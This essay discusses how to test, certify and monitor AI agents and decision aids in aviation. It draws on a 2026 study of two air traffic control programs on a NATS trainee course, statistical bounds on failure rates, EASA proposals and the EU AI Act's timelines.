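Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, put two experimental programs through part of the basic course for new controllers at NATS, which runs much of Britain's air traffic control. Trainees on the five-month course do about 30 practice exercises in a simulator and are then examined on exercises they haven't seen before. The researchers recreated the exercises in their own simulator and used the 39 objectives that instructors judge in practical sessions to test safety, controlling technique,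 planning, and coordination with neighbouring sectors. They left out radio communication and "human factors", such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake.

The two programs roughly represent the two design approaches. Hawk follows rules drawn from expert interviews, instructors' comments and training material. Falcon searches for efficient routes that keep aircraft apart and bring them to their agreed exit points, whether or not a controller would choose those routes.

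Each program controlled three half-hour exercises while an instructor watched, graded each skill on a four-point scale and wrote a report. A separate assessor then gave an overall grade for each skill. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every skill to pass. The table shows which skills the assessor found satisfactory.

| Program and date of test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
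|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither program passed. Hawk improved after its developers rewrote parts of it in response to the assessor's comments. Three of its aircraft missed their agreed exit levels in January, and none did in August. If both months used the same exercises, some of this gain may reflect repairs to the particular faults found in January.

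The safety grades are more informative than a count of accidents would be. Controllers on this course must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart, and Falcon did so throughout. It still failed, because trainees must also *ensure* separation by giving instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if no others followed. If a controller lets one aircraft climb towards another's level, planning to stop it in time, the two stay far enough apart unless the next call fails to get through. Hawk's assessor also found no loss of separation, but counted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

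The instructors' judgements were fairly consistent. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by programs. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 is complete agreement, and they agreed about as well on programs as on people. Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong, but a correlation of 0.59 still leaves a single instructor's grade rather uncertain.

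### What an examination for people takes for granted

Three exercises provide very little evidence on their own. A candidate with a 63% chance of failing any one exercise would still pass all three about one time in 20.

Examiners can accept such a small sample from people because they already know a lot about people. A trainee who keeps aircraft apart in three difficult exercises probably understands separation, and will still understand it when the call signs change. A program may lack that general understanding. The examination is also based on the mistakes trainees make, so examiners have little reason to test for mistakes that no trainee would make. For example, they don't check whether a student pilot would idle the engines at 2,000 feet because an altimeter gave a reading below ground level.

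The parts of the job that Carvell and colleagues left out also matter in real work. The programs sent instructions straight to the simulator, so no pilot could mishear them, and agreements with neighbouring sectors were fixed in advance. The basic course is only an early stage of a controller's training, so a program that passed it would still have been far from qualifying for a licence.

A controller who passes the examination may still have a blind spot, but the colleague at the next screen probably doesn't have exactly the same one. If an air traffic service installs copies of one program in every sector, they will all share that program's blind spots.

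The examination may also favour imitation for its own sake. Hawk got higher marks than Falcon for controlling technique in the individual January runs, and Carvell and colleagues attribute this to Hawk's more recognisable methods. Orderly, repeatable instructions help the pilots and controllers who work with them. But an examiner who marks down a safe plan because no human controller would have made it is measuring resemblance to humans, and a good system designed around its own failure modes could fail for that reason.

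Examiners can test a program thousands of times, which they couldn't do with a human candidate. They could rerun an exercise with a late pilot response, a missing radar return or a changed call sign, and see which change makes the program fail. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, Mallard, that is meant to run similar tests on its own plans before it gives any instruction. It takes its manoeuvres from a list of controllers' standard strategies, then simulates each one with different winds, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. It rejects any plan under which aircraft come too close.

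This addresses the fault that Hawk's assessor found, and it uses expert knowledge without assuming that it is always right. Kent and colleagues point out that a standard manoeuvre can solve one conflict and create a worse one farther along. So far they have only preliminary results from simplified scenarios and walkthroughs with controllers. They also ran their first tests in the same simulator that Mallard uses for planning, so an error in that simulator could distort both Mallard's plans and the test results.

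### Three billion hours

More testing helps only up to a point. If a system has a chance *p* of failing in any one hour, and the hours are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* hours without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. For small *p* it is very nearly

p = 3 / n

If a system runs for 3,000 hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 hours on average. The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliner systems is less than one in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

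By the same formula, Falcon's 90 minutes without a loss of separation only rule out a rate above two losses an hour. Hawk's seven recorded faults are much better evidence about its safety than its clean record, because faults in method are far more common than the accidents they might cause.

The formula also assumes that the test conditions resemble later use and that nobody changes the system. If developers update a program every month, each version starts its own count of test hours, and they must justify carrying over any evidence from earlier versions.

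Regulators therefore also ask engineers to work out what could cause a failure and what would stop it from becoming an accident. Suppose a system and a separate safeguard each fail once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can demonstrate each rate with 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. If the two fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which easily meets the target.

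But suppose one in 100 of the system's failures has a cause that also disables the safeguard, such as a sensor they share. The two then fail together about once in ten million hours, 100 times too often. Separate tests wouldn't reveal this, so engineers have to study the design for shared causes. If the safeguard is a pilot, as Boeing assumed for the 737 MAX, they have to examine the pilot's response just as closely.

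This kind of analysis is harder for a system that learned from data, because no engineer wrote the rules it follows. In a conference paper, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, notes that requirements can't describe such a system's behaviour as fully as they can that of conventional software. EASA also wants evidence about the training data and about how the system handles unusual inputs.

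### What European aviation regulators propose

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they decide. Level 1 systems, which include most decision aids, help a person gather information or make a decision. Level 2 systems make decisions or act automatically while a person oversees them, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human involvement.

The agency published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal planned for 2026 would adapt them to the rules of each branch of aviation. In June 2026 EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a further guidance paper that extends the work to Level 3. These documents show what the agency wants, but they are still proposals.

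EASA warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for, and whether people can realistically do what the applicant expects of them when things go wrong. The NTSB had asked for much the same after the 737 MAX crashes.

EASA proposes that an AI tool used in aviation organisations' work may not need formal qualification if someone or something fully and independently verifies its output. That is reasonable if a second program with different data does the checking, but much riskier if the verifier is a person who sees the tool's answer first. Many of Manzey's students followed the wrong diagnosis even though they had opened every reading to check it. An applicant who relies on human verification ought to show how many planted errors the verifiers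 catch.

### How far the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including human oversight (Article 14). The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including design requirements entered into force* lists Article 14 among the provisions with a grace period.

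| Rule | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI | In force |
| The European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account in aviation rules | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk requirements, including Article 14, for a list of sensitive uses such as biometric identification | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| The same requirements for AI in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

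Even after those dates, an aid already on the market is exempt from the requirements unless its makers change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and have to comply by 2 August 2030.

The Act affects civil aviation mostly indirectly. Its Article 108 requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes certain aviation rules, and the 2026 regulation extended this duty to more of the Commission's rule-making powers. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that aviation keeps its own authorities and certification process. The oversight requirements will therefore reach aircraft manufacturers through later aviation rules, which may adapt them.

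The duty to train staff is already in force, but it is weak because, under the amended text, organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. General training of this kind only partly protected Skitka's students, so it is unlikely to do much by itself.

The aviation duty covers only AI systems that are "safety components", and a decision aid may or may not be one. The European Union now defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. Under this definition, systems meant solely to assist users or improve efficiency don't have a safety purpose. A flight planner sold as a way to save fuel could be such a system, yet it could endanger an aircraft by routing it between two storms. Whether it is a safety component would then depend on whether bad advice that a pilot was free to refuse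 counts as a failure that "endangers" anyone. A designer who takes automation bias seriously should assume that it does.

### Should the machine have to be better than a person?

People stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, and training doesn't reliably prevent this. Some researchers therefore take the stricter view that nobody should use such a machine for high-stakes decisions unless it makes markedly fewer errors than a skilled person. It then matters much less whether the supervisor is paying attention.

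The formula for undetected errors gives a way to test this. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *D* the share of its errors that the user catches and corrects, and *u* the user's error rate alone. If all errors are equally harmful and the user otherwise accepts the advice, the machine reduces errors when

e × (1 − D) < u

If supervision lapses completely, *D* is zero and the machine must be better than the person. But the lapses in the experiments were usually partial. Skitka's students resisted about 35% of wrong instructions, and at that rate an aid could make one and a half times as many errors as its user would alone without increasing the final number of errors. In Manzey's second experiment, 77 of 88 students rejected the wrong diagnosis, and at that rate the aid could make eight times as many errors as its user. The threshold is therefore too strict as a general rule about average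 accuracy, and it would exclude aids that are worse than their users overall but good at the cases those users get wrong.

A margin is still a good idea because nobody knows *D* before a system goes into service, and *D* may fall as users relax and lose practice. A designer who assumes users will catch half of the errors could be badly wrong within a year.

But the threshold is too lenient for rare disasters. Suppose a person makes an average of 100 errors per 10,000 decisions, and each error does one unit of harm. An aid averages 20 errors, of which 19 do one unit of harm and one does 200. The aid makes a fifth as many errors but does 219 units of harm, compared with the person's 100. A trial of 10,000 decisions would almost certainly show that the aid was more accurate, but there is a 37% chance that the disastrous error would not occur during the trial. Even a high average accuracy therefore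 does not put a useful limit on the rate of such rare failures.

Evaluators should therefore make the comparison separately for each serious kind of error, using the 3/n formula to check which comparisons the evidence can support. Where the evidence is too weak, designers can limit what the aid may do. For example, an insurer could let a program approve simple claims but never refuse one, so that every refusal comes from a person.

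"Better than a person" also doesn't specify which person. A program that beats the average trainee may be worse than the pair it would replace, an experienced controller with a colleague at the next desk.

### Watching a copy

Tests before approval can't cover everything, so someone has to monitor the system in use. EASA suggests that authorities ask how an organisation will detect declining performance, changes in the incoming data, misuse and unexpected behaviour. The signs to look for depend on how the system was meant to work.

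The natural way to test a system that imitates experts is to measure how often it disagrees with them. Each month, an organisation could have experts decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's advice. If they normally disagree with it on 5% of cases, a sample of 200 should contain about ten disagreements. Twenty would be well outside the usual variation and worth investigating.

The experts have to decide before they see the aid's output, because otherwise agreement can stay high while decisions get worse. People who have worked with an aid for years may come to judge as it does, and then agreement rises even if both are drifting away from good practice. The sample should therefore include some experts who don't use the aid. A real change in expert practice, for instance after a new separation rule, will also show up as disagreement, and in that case the system that imitates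 the experts is out of date.

Comparing a system that imitates experts with the experts themselves cannot reveal the errors they share. To find those errors, the organisation needs to check the system's decisions against outcomes, such as the weather that followed or the patient's later diagnosis. If the system's suggestions shape later situations, the organisation also needs to check how far current cases differ from those in the training records, because the system is least reliable in situations the experts never faced.

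### Watching a system with its own failure modes

If designers know what triggers a failure, they can count how often the trigger occurs instead of waiting for the failure. Suppose that on one flight in 1,000 the shortest route runs between two growing storms, that the planner proposes that route in a fifth of those cases, and that crews accept it four times in ten. In a year of 10,000 flights, the airline should expect ten triggers and two bad suggestions, but less than one accepted bad route. It would therefore learn almost nothing from a year with no incidents, whereas 20 triggers instead of ten would suggest that the danger had doubled. That could happen without any change to the program, for example if the airline added summer flights to Texas.

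Changes to the inputs need watching too. A new sensor, a revised weather model or a different data supplier can invalidate corrections that used to work well, as with Model Output Statistics. The safest course is to treat such a change as a change to the aid and repeat the tests for the aid's known failures.

Near-miss reports can reveal triggers that nobody had thought of, but only if people file them. The two crews who encountered the autothrottle fault on the Turkish aircraft before its crash never reported it. Automatic records are more complete, and a program could search them for signs of a near miss, such as a recommendation that the crew reversed within minutes.

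The number of reports can also stay the same while more errors go unnoticed. If an aid makes 50 errors and users notice 80% of them, they file 40 reports. If a year later it makes 80 errors and users notice half, they again file 40, but unnoticed errors have risen from 10 to 40. To tell these situations apart, an organisation has to measure what share of errors its users catch, for instance by planting known errors in regular simulator sessions.

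The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. The European Union has dropped its plan for a compulsory monitoring template, partly so that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template. This flexibility suits systems that fail in different ways, but it leaves each provider to decide which failures to look for.
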